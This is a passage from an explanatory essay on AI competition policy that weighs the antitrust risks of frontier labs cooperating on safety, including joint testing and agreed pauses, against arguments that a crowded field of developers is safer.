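Joint safety work could slow development, or at least make it safer, without reducing the number of developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several forms, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents, sharing computing power for safety research and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and six companies exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead's list of the forum's members includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

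The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. Sharing methods for detecting deception in a model is unlikely to hurt customers. Sharing release dates or details of unreleased models could help rivals coordinate their business plans. An agreed pause carries the most risk, because it delays a product that customers want, and competition authorities could treat it as a restriction on output. Companies that lose a private antitrust case in the United States pay three times the damage they caused.

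A good purpose may not be enough to defend an agreement among developers to pause. In 1978 an American engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Developers could argue that a pause which prevents a catastrophe differs from a ban on bidding, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

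In 2024 the two federal competition agencies withdrew their joint guidelines, which had accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Felstead reports that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law permits. He argues that even unfounded fear of a lawsuit can deter useful work, though a company that does not want to cooperate can also use the law as an excuse.

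Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new legal protection, modelled on laws that already cover joint research and information sharing. One of these laws, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint research project against its harm to competition. Partners who notify the authorities beforehand also risk only single rather than triple damages. The Act suits joint tests and technical standards fairly well, but it suits a pause badly because the partners would be agreeing to do less research.

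Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. In his model, slower research leaves more computing power for serving customers, who get more from today's models but wait longer for better ones. He does not claim that this makes an exemption harmless. The White House accord raises a milder form of the problem because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards.

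A government can remove most of the antitrust risk by setting the rule itself, because companies that obey a law on testing or training speed are not conspiring with one another. An antitrust exemption is more useful where no such law exists. It would be safer if it covered only named activities, required notice to the authorities and expired unless Congress renewed it. Without these limits, the leading developers could use safety meetings to agree on prices or to write standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

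### The case for a crowded field

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that concentration would be the greater danger. His main historical example is Western Union, which absorbed its rivals in the American telegraph industry and then neglected its network while charging high prices. He expects a few dominant AI companies to capture their regulators in a similar way. Customers with many models to choose from can also demand safer ones. Frazier thinks the risks of xAI's Grok have made some companies slower to adopt it than comparable versions of ChatGPT.

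That argument is most convincing for harms that customers can see and would pay to avoid. A business notices if a chatbot insults its clients, but it cannot easily judge whether a developer might lose control of its next model, and it would bear only a small part of the damage. Frazier concedes that having many frontier developers may make loss of control or the theft of a model more likely. He thinks this risk is worth taking because he treats the harm from concentration as practically certain.

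Concentrated power would be a serious harm even if every model worked as intended. A single developer with a long lead could dictate terms to customers and perhaps to governments, and a government that owned the developer would face few outside limits on how it used the technology. Rivals limit that power as long as customers and staff can leave for them.

Developers can also find one another's mistakes, as OpenAI and Anthropic tried to do. If each independent team has an even chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, two teams will catch it 75 per cent of the time and five will catch it 97 per cent of the time. A thirteenth team would add almost nothing. The benefit also depends on access, because a rival that sees only the finished product may miss a flaw it would have found in the training records.

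More developers may try more approaches to safety, much as parallel laboratories improved the odds in the example based on Qian and Xu's work. But when companies copy the same published methods, there are fewer independent attempts than companies, and a subsidy for catching up with the leader encourages copying. Frazier proposes public computing clusters and shared research on basic problems, including how to make models reliably do what people intend. A university team with publicly funded chips could test a new safety method on an existing open-weight model, adding to the variety of approaches without adding another competitor.
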